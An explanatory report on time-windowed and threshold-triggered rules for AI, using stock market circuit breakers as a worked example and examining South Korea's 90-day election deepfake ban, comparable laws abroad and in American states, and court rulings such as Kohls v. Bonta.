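# Time-windowed and context-triggered rules for AI: election windows, compute thresholds and emergency powers

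## What a conditional rule is and how one is built

A conditional rule imposes duties only while a stated condition holds, or only after it has come about. For example, a drought ban on garden hoses takes effect when the authorities declare a drought, and it lapses when the reservoirs fill up again. Most rules, such as the law against fraud, apply all the time. Governments have long used conditional rules in finance, public health and elections, and in the 2020s they began to write them for artificial intelligence (AI).

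A conditional rule's trigger is the fact or decision that switches it on, and AI rules use four kinds. The first is a calendar window, such as the 90 days before a vote, when South Korea bans election deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by AI, of something that did not happen). The second is an event or setting. Chinese AI companies, for example, switch off some chatbot features during the hours of the national university entrance exam. The third is a numerical threshold above which a rule applies. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The fourth is a declared emergency. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority decided that its concerns about ChatGPT could not wait for the usual procedure, and issued an order that took effect at once.

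These kinds can overlap. For example, some AI companies' own safety rules apply once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, a trigger that is partly an event and partly a threshold.

The European figure of 10^25 refers to training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output improves. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and a machine that did a billion billion operations every second would need nearly four months to reach it. Legislators care about this total because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and they worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models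 of their time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, and some laws define the term more narrowly.

### The five parts

Any conditional rule, whatever its trigger, has five parts.

1. The condition is the state of affairs on which the rule depends, such as an approaching election.
2. The measure is the way to find out whether the condition holds: counting back from polling day, say, or adding up a developer's computing records.
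3. The decider is the person or body that determines whether the condition holds. It can be a court, a minister, a computer, or the very company that the rule binds.
4. The duty is what somebody must do, or stop doing, once the rule is on.
5. The end is whatever switches the rule off again. A sunset clause, which ends a rule or power on a set date unless legislators renew it, is one way to do this, and France put an end date on its trial of AI video surveillance for the 2024 Olympics.

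Drafters can easily forget the fifth part. An election window ends automatically, but a model that has passed 10^25 operations can never drop back below that threshold, so its developer's duties continue until someone has both the power and a reason to lift them.

### A worked example: stock market circuit breakers

The market-wide circuit breaker on American stock exchanges is a conditional rule in which all five parts are easy to see. It pauses all share trading in the country when prices fall very far in one day. The exchanges adopted the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies' share prices, lost 22.6%. A presidential task force on that crash had pointed out that trading breaks down in a panic anyway, and argued that a planned stop is better than one caused by chaos and failing systems.

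The current version uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies. Each morning a central data system takes the index's previous close and calculates levels 7%, 13% and 20% below it. After a close of 5,000 points, the levels would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The system receives a new index value every second from the opening of regular trading at 9:30 a.m. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day. Neither applies at or after 3:25 p.m., according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the official summary for investors. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

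Exchanges adopted these levels in 2012. The market first reached one in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it hit Level 1 four times in ten days. The details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchange representatives wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

| Date in 2020 | Trading halted at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
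|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each halt covered more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Some trading continued after the halts began. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of these late trades. The Chicago futures exchange CME does not receive the automatic signal, so its staff manually halted trading after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

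These were delays in carrying out a halt that had already begun. The rule left almost no room for dispute about whether a halt was due. A computer compares a public index with a set threshold, a small group of exchanges that already know how to stop trading must carry out the halt, and the halt ends at a set time. The index is also hard to disturb. The MWCB Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product because a burst of orders can jolt a single product's price. In December 2020, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell most of the way back in less than a second.

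Even this rule needs updating. The exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) filed to change how trading resumes after a Level 3 halt because some exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. The meaning of "the rest of the day" is much less clear in such a market.

### Whether traders rush to sell as a halt nears

A suspected drawback of a public threshold is that people can anticipate it. Traders who fear that a trading halt will trap them may sell early, and their selling may push the market into the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

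The best theoretical case for it comes from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), which compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. Nobody can sell during a halt, so investors become less willing to hold shares as one gets closer. Prices must then drop further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still. The researchers also looked for this pattern in trades of S&P 500 futures (contracts that follow the index) between 2013 and 2020, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Because halts are rare, they studied the approach to one by measuring how far the market stood from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading picked up and prices swung more, and the swings grew at an increasing rate near the threshold. These results fit the model, but it is harder to rule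 out that prices swing more in any steep fall, with or without a breaker.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 with a first threshold of only 5%. The market hit that threshold on two of the first four days, and China abolished the breaker soon afterwards. Later that year, a committee advising the US regulator cited evidence from China when it suggested raising the American Level 1 threshold from 7% back to 10%.

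The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching the threshold, and that on the halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, to a different low each time, but never reached 13%. This evidence is weak, because where the index stopped falling is little guide to how fast it approached 7%, and because the exchanges were reviewing their own rule. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study of second-by-second trading published by the exchanges' international industry group, offers a stronger objection. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was very little trading before them to study.

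*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that researchers were still divided over the effect after nearly three decades of work. A reasonable guess is that the effect is real where the threshold is close to ordinary price swings, as in China, and modest or absent at 7% in the United States. Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, similarly advises regulators to set wider thresholds in more volatile markets.

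The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American markets, was more cautious than the exchanges about whether the halts calmed the market. It made the rule permanent in March 2022. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), found that the halts had worked mechanically and had done no apparent harm, but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Prices usually swing most at the opening and settle during the morning, so calmer trading after an early halt is weak evidence that the halt calmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison-group method and found larger price swings immediately after reopening, together with more buying of the worst-hit stocks. In approving the rule, the SEC required the exchanges to report after every halt and to review the design whenever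 the market falls 5%.

### Rules, standards and the reasons for a condition

In 1988 the exchanges chose what legal scholars call a rule over a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before anybody acts, as in "trading stops for 15 minutes after a 7% fall." A standard, such as "exchanges must stop trading when the market becomes disorderly," gets its content afterwards, when a judge or an official applies it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to follow and apply, because people have to work out what the words require and adjudicators have to do so again later. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as a rule's drafters intended when they can easily find out what it requires. On March 16, 2020 the exchanges had one second,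 which was too short to interpret a standard.

AI developers have more time than that, but they too want to know their duties before they pay for a large training run. However, not every part of a conditional rule has to be precise. Legislators can set an exact number as the condition and attach a duty as loose as "take reasonable care", and people will then argue about what the duty requires instead of whether the rule applies.

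A legislator might want an exact condition for the sake of certainty, but the reasons for having a condition at all are more political. One reason is that a conditional rule burdens people less than a permanent one. Between 2013 and the end of March 2020, the American circuit breaker halted trading four times for 15 minutes each, an hour in total. A permanent limit on selling would have restricted traders far more. A compute threshold likewise spares students and small companies. Another reason is compromise, since opponents who would block a permanent ban may accept one that lasts 90 days or expires after a trial. Temporary rules can become permanent, however. The current circuit breaker levels began as a pilot in 2012, and the SEC made them permanent ten years later.

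Legislators may also use a conditional rule when they cannot tell whether a technology will do serious harm. They can write the duty now and have it apply only if a warning sign appears, but they must choose that sign based on what they know when they write the rule.

Rule-makers nearly always choose a proxy as the trigger, something easy to measure that stands in for the rule's real concern. Stock exchanges worry about a market that has run out of buyers, and they use a fall in the index as the proxy. Training compute stands in for what a model can do. The last weeks before an election stand in for the period when a fake could sway voters before anyone could correct it. No proxy matches its target exactly, so a rule built on one can be over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones.

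The circuit breaker has done both. The 1988 version used points instead of percentages, with the first halt at a 250-point fall in the Dow, which was then 12%. Share prices rose so much that by July 1996 the same 250 points amounted to 4.5%, according to the SEC, so the rule had become over-inclusive with its wording unchanged. The exchanges raised the number to 350 in early 1997, and on October 27 of that year the market reached it with a fall of 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour, resumed, and then closed for the day when the fall reached the second threshold, at about 7%. SEC staff afterwards found little sign that buyers had run out, and counted 11 earlier days since 1945 with a fall as large as the one that triggered the first halt.

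The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and set the first threshold at 10%. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the market dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and some shares traded for a penny. The circuit breaker did not trigger because the drop was smaller than 10%. That under-inclusive failure led to the present threshold of 7%.

Moving a threshold up or down in this way only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy. Vereckey reports that Chen would like regulators to look beyond price for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Chen saw no obvious sign of such trading in March 2020. But somebody would have to decide within seconds what counts as disorderly, while the people who stood to lose from a halt disputed the answer.

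## South Korea's 90-day ban on election deepfakes

In 2023, South Korean legislators banned campaigning with realistic AI-made material in the 90 days before a vote, even if everything in it is true. They wanted to keep fake videos from swaying voters, and this rule mostly avoids the need to decide which videos are false. A ban on false videos would require someone to make that decision quickly, while rival campaigns argued about the answer.

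Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act criminalizes making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for campaigning from 90 days before election day until the day itself. It covers AI-made sounds, images and videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality", as translated in Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025). The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $34,000), and people who only pass a video on are also liable.

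Outside the 90-day window, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them as virtual. The penalty for omitting the label is up to 10 million won, according to Asia Economy's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*, and the law sets heavier penalties for anyone who also spreads false information with an unlabeled deepfake.

The ban is triggered by an approaching election and starts 90 days before the vote. Several bodies decide whether someone has broken the rules. The National Election Commission, which runs the country's elections, looks for illegal posts, asks platforms to delete them and fines people who omit labels. Police investigate the more serious cases, and courts convict. The ban ends with the vote, but the authorities generally have another six months to bring charges.

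The 90-day window is harder to apply when the election date isn't known in advance, as in 2025. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office on April 4, and the election for his successor took place on June 3. Ninety days before June 3 was March 5, so a month of the window had already passed when the court's ruling triggered the election.

### How legislators arrived at 90 days

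AI campaigning in South Korea began as a novelty in the 2022 presidential race, when Yoon's party released videos of an AI avatar of him giving cheeky answers to questions. The videos were popular with voters in their 20s and 30s. The commission allowed deepfakes at the time, provided that campaigns labelled them and kept them free of falsehood and slander, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. In that June's local elections, some of the party's candidates used fake videos in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to endorse them. The commission could do little because the election law had no applicable penalty, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

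A special committee of the National Assembly took up the issue in November 2023. It first leaned towards allowing AI material with a label, and members discussed how AI might make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, then a committee member and later leader of the People Power Party, argued that a fake video was hard to define in law and that the scope for abuse was wide. His argument helped move the committee towards a blanket ban. A meeting on November 24 ended in deadlock, and there was talk of dropping the bill. On December 4 the two main parties agreed on a compromise that would require labels in normal times and ban AI material close to the vote. The Assembly passed the bill on December 20.

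The committee took the 90-day period from an existing rule that stopped legislators from reporting on their own work to voters in the last 90 days before a general election. That rule presumably exists because such reports are a form of advertising that challengers lack. Committee members also looked at American laws, including a 60-day one in California, but there is no sign that they asked how long a deepfake influences voters or how long a correction takes to reach them. Korean campaigns were at least already familiar with the date.

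The first window was shorter than planned. According to Asia Economy's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, Kim Young-bae, the subcommittee's chair, told reporters that the ban would start on January 11, 2024. But the act took effect a month after its promulgation, which could not have happened before December 20, 2023, so the ban could not have applied before January 20.

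Although the ban does not depend on whether a clip is false, someone still has to judge whether it is realistic enough to fool people and whether its maker was campaigning. Asked how the commission would judge whether someone was campaigning, Kim said that it would use its existing criteria. In Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards, the 90-day window is a rule, while the definition of what is banned during it is closer to a standard.

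The commission has read that standard broadly. In April 2025, it and the internet industry's self-regulatory body told web portals that an election deepfake is illegal if there is even a slight possibility of it misleading voters, according to Asia Economy's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The commission also warned ordinary voters. 한국법률일보's examples of illegal electioneering include posting an AI image or cloned voice of a candidate you like with a few words of support.

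Such material can be mild. An image from May 2026 showed a man from behind, wearing a party jacket and carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, a party leader who was running in a by-election. Thousands of people saw the image before it emerged that it was AI-generated, and Cho's campaign denied any involvement. If the maker wanted to help Cho, they probably committed a crime, though it is hard to see how believing he had gone shopping could harm voters.

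### Deletion requests and prosecutions

| Election | Illegal deepfake posts | People police investigated | People police referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 388 | – | – |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 (a week before the vote) | 87 | 26 |

*Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) gives the post counts for 2024 and 2025 and describes them as material that the authorities detected. Asia Economy's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, the source for 2026, treats the 2025 figure as a count of deletion requests, so the commission seems to request deletion of nearly everything it finds. The 2026 count, as of May 27, had risen by about 212 posts a day from 8,832 a week earlier. At that pace, it would have passed the 2025 figure the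 next day and finished near 12,000.

Very few of these posts led to anything beyond a deletion request. By May 20, 2026, there had been 8,832 requests, while the authorities had made two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one formal step for every 252 requests. At most one of the complaints can have been about the 90-day ban, since the other dates from February and the window opened on March 5.

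The ratio somewhat exaggerates the leniency, because a request concerns a post, while a complaint concerns a person who may have posted dozens of times. The police also find cases without the commission's help. They investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the 2026 elections, according to *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026), a report on the final police figures. They referred 30% of them to prosecutors, about the same share as for election suspects in general (32%). The 87 were about 1% of the 8,192 people police investigated over those elections, as bribery and lies told without deepfakes remain far more common, or at least easier to catch.

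Since December 2025, the commission has had a 440-member team working on false information and defamation, including deepfakes. The team uses a detection program called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with an electronics research institute. A commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on the program because the naked eye is no longer enough.

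The forensic service and the interior ministry built a detection model for the 2026 elections, which Ahn reports is about 92% accurate. Suppose the model is right 92% of the time on both real and fake clips, and 50 of every 1,000 clips it checks are fake. It would catch 46 of the 50 fakes but also flag 76 of the 950 real clips, so most of its alarms would be false. Someone has to check the flagged clips by hand, and no detector can determine whether the maker of a clip was campaigning.

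The commission also has trouble seeing what is shared in private group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. A convincing fake in a family or church group is arguably more dangerous than one on an open forum, where strangers will challenge it. The counts therefore leave out much of what worried lawmakers.

Korean platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete an illegal election post after a request, and foreign platforms took 13.6 days, according to figures that the commission gave to a member of the National Assembly (Asia Economy, *Rep. Jung Heeyong*). The figures cover illegal election posts of every kind from 2022 to 2025. A fake that the commission finds on Facebook or YouTube in the last two weeks before an election may well still be up on election day. Another 11,105 posts were never deleted, about nine in ten of them on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. If deepfakes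 follow the same pattern, the ban works worst in the last days of the window, when there is least time to correct a fake.

People who think a deletion request is wrong can sue, but the ruling can come too late to help. On April 13, 2020, two days before a general election, a regional commission asked for the deletion of several posts from a women's online community. The site's operator went to court over the request, which had nothing to do with deepfakes. In December 2025, more than five years after the vote, the Supreme Court overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back for another hearing (대법원, *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소*, 2025).

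### Which case came first

News reports have described three different cases as the first enforcement of the law. Each was a first in some sense, because Article 82-8 and the surrounding provisions create several offences.

The election commission filed the first criminal complaint under the 90-day ban on May 29, 2025, five days before the presidential election. It accused three YouTube channel operators of posting images of the two main candidates in prison uniforms 35 times, along with 10 news-style videos with AI-generated presenters, according to Asia Economy's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. The presenters could plausibly fool someone. The prison images look more like crude political cartoons, though the commission evidently thought them realistic enough for the ban to apply.

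In December 2025 a local branch of the commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each (about $3,400) for leaving labels off deepfakes about the June 2026 elections. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls this the first enforcement of the law. The fines came well before the 90-day window, so they were the first penalties for breaking the labelling duty.

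In the February 2026 case, a man who hoped to become mayor of a district in Ulsan posted a fake news video in which a presenter reported that *Time* magazine had picked him as the person to lead the district. The commission filed a complaint on February 9. It was the first complaint under the clause that increases the penalty for spreading false information with a deepfake, as 이 (2026) explains in *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*. Korea JoongAng Daily describes it as the first report to police since the deepfake provisions came in, but the YouTubers had been reported earlier. News came in December 2026 that the Ulsan District Court had convicted the man and fined him 2 million won.

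So a would-be mayor who invented an endorsement from *Time* paid less than half as much as two people who failed to add a label. If he had posted the same video a month later, after March 5, the 90-day ban would have applied, with a minimum fine of 10 million won. Fixed dates let everyone check when the ban applies, but they also mean that the same video can be treated differently depending on when it is posted.

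### Whether the ban deters anyone

The rise from 388 posts to 10,510 in little more than a year is weak evidence that the ban failed. AI video tools were much cruder in early 2024, the first window was shorter, and a presidential race attracts more attention than a parliamentary one. The commission may also have searched harder the second time. Nobody knows how many posts there would have been without the law, because the counts can't include posts it deterred.

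The 2026 total was on course to be only slightly higher than the 2025 total, which is odder because the tools had improved for another year and the commission had a bigger operation. The threat of prison may have begun to deter people, or they may care less about district mayors than about presidents, or they may have moved to KakaoTalk.

The ban probably restrains official campaigns but does little about their supporters. Candidates risk their careers and have lawyers to consult, whereas a supporter making pictures at home may not know that this is a crime. The commission official who spoke to Korea JoongAng Daily said people often complained, asking why it was interfering with posts made out of "fan support." The threat of seven years in prison cannot deter people who don't know about the offence, and even those who do know run little risk, because there are so few criminal complaints per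 deletion request.

One could test the guess by comparing official campaigns' posts from the week before the window opens with those from the week after. If their labelled AI videos disappear when it opens, the ban is working on the campaigns, but it would also be mainly removing deepfakes that were honestly labelled. The comparison also requires a count of lawful, labelled posts, and the commission's totals cover only illegal ones.

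### The constitutional challenge

Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, filed a complaint against the ban with the Constitutional Court on October 1, 2025. It mainly objects that the ban is too broad. The offence applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person in it consented or the maker labelled it. It can therefore cover satire, reconstructions of real events that no camera recorded, campaign adverts that used AI only to make the weather look better, and even people who campaign behind an invented face because they fear retaliation. Open Net calls the law unprecedented worldwide and objects in principle to singling out a technology, since people have always used new tools to express themselves more vividly.

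It also argues that the ban is unnecessary. Publishing false facts about a candidate was already a crime, and the commission had said before 2023 that this crime covered deceptive deepfakes. This is a good point, but it is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding in 2022 that it could do little about the fake presidential endorsements. Prosecutions for falsehood are also slow. The *Time* video was a blatant fake, but the conviction still came ten months after the complaint and six months after the election.

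The government has mostly defended action against fake news, which is narrower than the actual ban. On April 14, 2026, 50 days before the local elections, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok called a ministers' meeting on fair elections more than a month earlier than usual because of AI fakes. Kim argued that fake news is a challenge to democracy and a crime, and has nothing to do with free expression. The justice ministry's account, *정부, 투명하고 공정한 선거관리 총력 지원* (법무부, 2026), adds that prosecutors had 596 investigators working on election offences.

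All of this supports punishing lies, but it does not explain why a truthful, clearly labelled video should be a crime. According to Asia Economy's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026), the interior minister confirmed the same day that AI campaigning is illegal with or without a label.

A better defence of the ban is that labels are easy to remove, since anyone can crop a video or film it from a screen and pass it on. A rule based on how a clip was made, rather than whether it is true, also lets officials act within days without ruling on which party's claims are correct. These reasons seem to make a decent case for banning realistic fakes of candidates in the final weeks, but a much weaker one for banning AI-generated sunshine.

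The Constitutional Court has apparently not yet ruled on the complaint, but it has ruled on other election windows. On November 26, 2026, it unanimously struck down an old ban on handing out documents for or against a candidate in the 180 days before a vote. The case arose from a leaflet campaign two days before the 2021 by-election for mayor of Seoul, according to 곽 (2026) in *헌재 "'선거 180일전부터 문서 살포 금지' 舊선거법은 위헌"*. The judges objected that the ban suppressed political speech for a long time, including speech that did not clearly harm the fairness of the election. Their ruling covers only the old text, and the legislature had already cut the period to 120 days in 2023. The court has also upheld a complete ban on campaigning on election day, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules Pre-Amendment Article 254 of the Public Official Election Act*.

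In July 2022 the judges also struck down a ban on assemblies that applied only during the official campaign, which lasts two or three weeks. Heo's *Constitutional Court Rules 'Public Official Election Act' Banning Assemblies During Election Period* reports that they held that an abstract risk to fairness could not justify the ban. The deepfake ban's 90-day length, which would be borderline if the judges objected only to long windows, may therefore matter less than whether the government can show a concrete danger from everything the ban covers.

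The ban looks hardest to defend where it covers labelled videos and obvious satire. But it leaves people free to make the same point in words, drawings or real footage, so it restricts speech less than the document ban did. If the court does object, it might well uphold the core of the law and ask for exceptions.

### Singapore, Brazil and Japan

Singapore's ban has no fixed length. It runs from when the government calls an election until the polls close, which in 2025 was 18 days. It is also narrower than South Korea's, covering realistic depictions of candidates doing or saying things they did not. Unlike South Korea's window in 2025, it cannot open before anyone knows about the election. But someone can release a damaging fake the day before the election is called. In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court went further than either country and banned deepfakes in election campaigning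 outright, with no window. The short window around the vote in its 2026 rules is in addition to that ban.

Japan has adopted roughly the rule that the Korean committee first planned. From March 1, 2027, anyone who distributes election material online with AI-made or AI-altered images or video must label it, at any time of year. The law exempts trivial alterations, as well as drawings and animation that nobody would mistake for real footage, according to the official summary, 総務省's *公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律 概要*. Large platforms will also have to take steps against harmful election content and report on those steps every year. Most of the satirists and anonymous campaigners on Open Net's list could continue under such a law if they added a label. But someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to label a fake, so in the last days before a vote Japanese officials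 will still face the question of whether a video is false, which the South Korean ban was meant to avoid.

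## Election windows in American states and what courts made of them

Most American states now regulate election deepfakes, some with a ban like South Korea's and many more with a labelling requirement like Japan's. By August 2026 such laws were in effect in 29 states, and federal judges had blocked the laws in two others, California and Hawaii, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Texas passed the first such law in June 2019. Congress has set no national standard.

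Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that in July 2025, 18 of the 28 states with election deepfake laws applied them only within a certain number of days of an election. The most common window is 90 days, as in South Korea, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, but the lengths vary widely.

| State | When the rule applies | Duty | Status |
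|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days before an election | Ban | In force |
| Montana | 60 days before certain elections | Disclosure | In force |
| Colorado | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Disclosure | In force |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party convention, and from the start of absentee voting | Ban | In force, lawsuits pending |
| California (AB 2839) | 120 days before an election, in some cases until 60 days after | Ban, with exceptions for some labelled content | Struck down |
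| Hawaii (Act 191) | February of each even-numbered year until the general election | Ban, except with a label | Struck down |
| Maryland | All year | Ban | In force |

Texas, Minnesota and Maryland ban some election deepfakes even when they are labeled. In Texas, anyone who makes a deepfake video to hurt a candidate or sway the result, and publishes it within the window, risks a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024). Nearly all the other states with such laws require only disclosure. MultiState also lists Oregon as having a ban, but the Wyoming survey and Axios treat its law as a disclosure rule.

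A ban that exempts labelled material can work much like a disclosure requirement, as in Hawaii. The freedom this leaves speakers depends on the label, and both Hawaii and California required very large labels.

Massachusetts passed a deepfake law on November 20, 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, with a sunset clause that ended it on February 1, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

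### The campaign-ad windows of 2002

American legislators used election windows well before deepfakes. In the 1990s, federal law barred companies and unions from using their general funds for ads that told people how to vote, but the courts applied the ban only to ads with explicit phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". So advertisers left those phrases out and urged viewers to phone a named politician and complain.

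The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 barred companies and unions from paying for any broadcast, cable or satellite ad that named a federal candidate and reached that candidate's voters in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election.

The Supreme Court upheld this ban by five votes to four in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). The majority thought the test easy to understand and apply, and accepted evidence that most ads naming a candidate in those weeks aimed to influence the vote. The ban would also cover some ads about real political issues, but a group could still run these by leaving out the candidate's name or paying through a separate political fund.

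The Court narrowed the ban four years later. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, had wanted to run ads in August 2004 asking people to tell their two senators, one of whom was up for re-election, to stop blocking judicial nominees. In the controlling opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts limited the ban to ads that nobody could reasonably read as anything but an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Applying the ban now depended largely on judging what each ad meant, rather than simply checking its date. Roberts gave timing almost no weight in that judgment, because every ad the law covered ran shortly before an election.

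*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) ended the ban altogether. The case concerned a film attacking Hillary Clinton, which a nonprofit wanted to offer on demand during the 2008 primaries. California and Korea treat the final weeks as the time when voters most need protection, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, argued that restricting speech does the most damage in those weeks because that is when voters start to pay attention. Eight of the nine justices still upheld the law's disclosure requirements, which use the same 30- and 60-day windows and remain in force.

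### Strict scrutiny and the 100 feet around a polling place

In *Citizens United* the Court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which most laws fail. Courts generally use it when a government restricts speech because of its content. The government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest, meaning a goal important enough to justify restricting speech, and is narrowly tailored to that goal. The law fails if a measure that restricts less speech would also work.

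In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place on election day. Four justices found that the ban survived strict scrutiny, and a fifth upheld it on other grounds. The four relied heavily on history. Every state had a similar zone, and these zones had spread with the secret ballot as a remedy for bribery and intimidation at the polls. The four did not require Tennessee to prove that 100 feet was exactly the right distance. The state's supreme court had suggested 25 feet, but the four reasoned that the additional 75 feet took only about 15 seconds to walk.

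*Burson* is probably the best precedent for an election window, because a judge who follows it will not argue over whether 60 days would be enough instead of 90. But it is a weak precedent for restricting a fake that someone watches at home in August. The four justices relaxed the burden of proof only for speech that threatens to interfere with the act of voting itself, and the Tennessee zone restricted people for one day in a small area.

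### How California's 120 days became a year

The California law began with a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, posted on July 26, 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice thanked President Biden for exposing "his senility" in a debate and admitted to knowing nothing about running the country. Elon Musk reposted the video, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it should be illegal.

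The state senate then removed an exemption for satire from a pending bill, AB 2839, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents some of the law's challengers. Newsom signed the bill on September 17, and it took effect immediately.

AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes of candidates if the content was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who saw or heard the material could sue.

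The window ran from 120 days before an election in California and, for some content, until 60 days after it. But California holds a lot of elections. Three of them, on November 5, 2024, February 5, 2025 and April 29, 2025, give these dates:

| Election | Window opens | Window closes, with the extra 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | July 8, 2024 | January 4, 2025 |
| February 5, 2025 | October 8, 2024 | April 6, 2025 |
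| April 29, 2025 | December 30, 2024 | June 28, 2025 |

Each window opens before the previous one closes, so together they cover 356 days without a break. Without the extra 60 days, they cover 296. The law did not exist until September, so the start of this period is theoretical, but the same pattern could recur whenever elections fall this close together.

This arithmetic assumes that any election, however local, opens the window for the whole state. If the window opened only for candidates in that election, each candidate's window would be shorter, but the rule would be harder to apply because people would need to know who was running where and when. A state assembly committee noticed this problem with AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes around elections. Platforms would have had to find the election date of every candidate in a reported video,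 including candidates in small local races. At least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026, even without write-ins, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026).

Hawaii's window was so long that it had no such overlaps. In 2026 it would have run for 275 days, from February 2 to November 3, which makes it hard to describe the rule as targeting the last minute before an election.

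### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Kohls sued the day Newsom signed the bill. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, after 15 days in force, and ruled against the whole law the following August. The reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Mendez first found that the law restricted speech because of its content. It also favored one viewpoint, since it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. And it treated speakers differently, for example by letting candidates post labelled fakes of themselves.

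California compared the banned material to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment mostly does not protect. The judge rejected the comparison. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 extended that right to almost anybody who came across the video.

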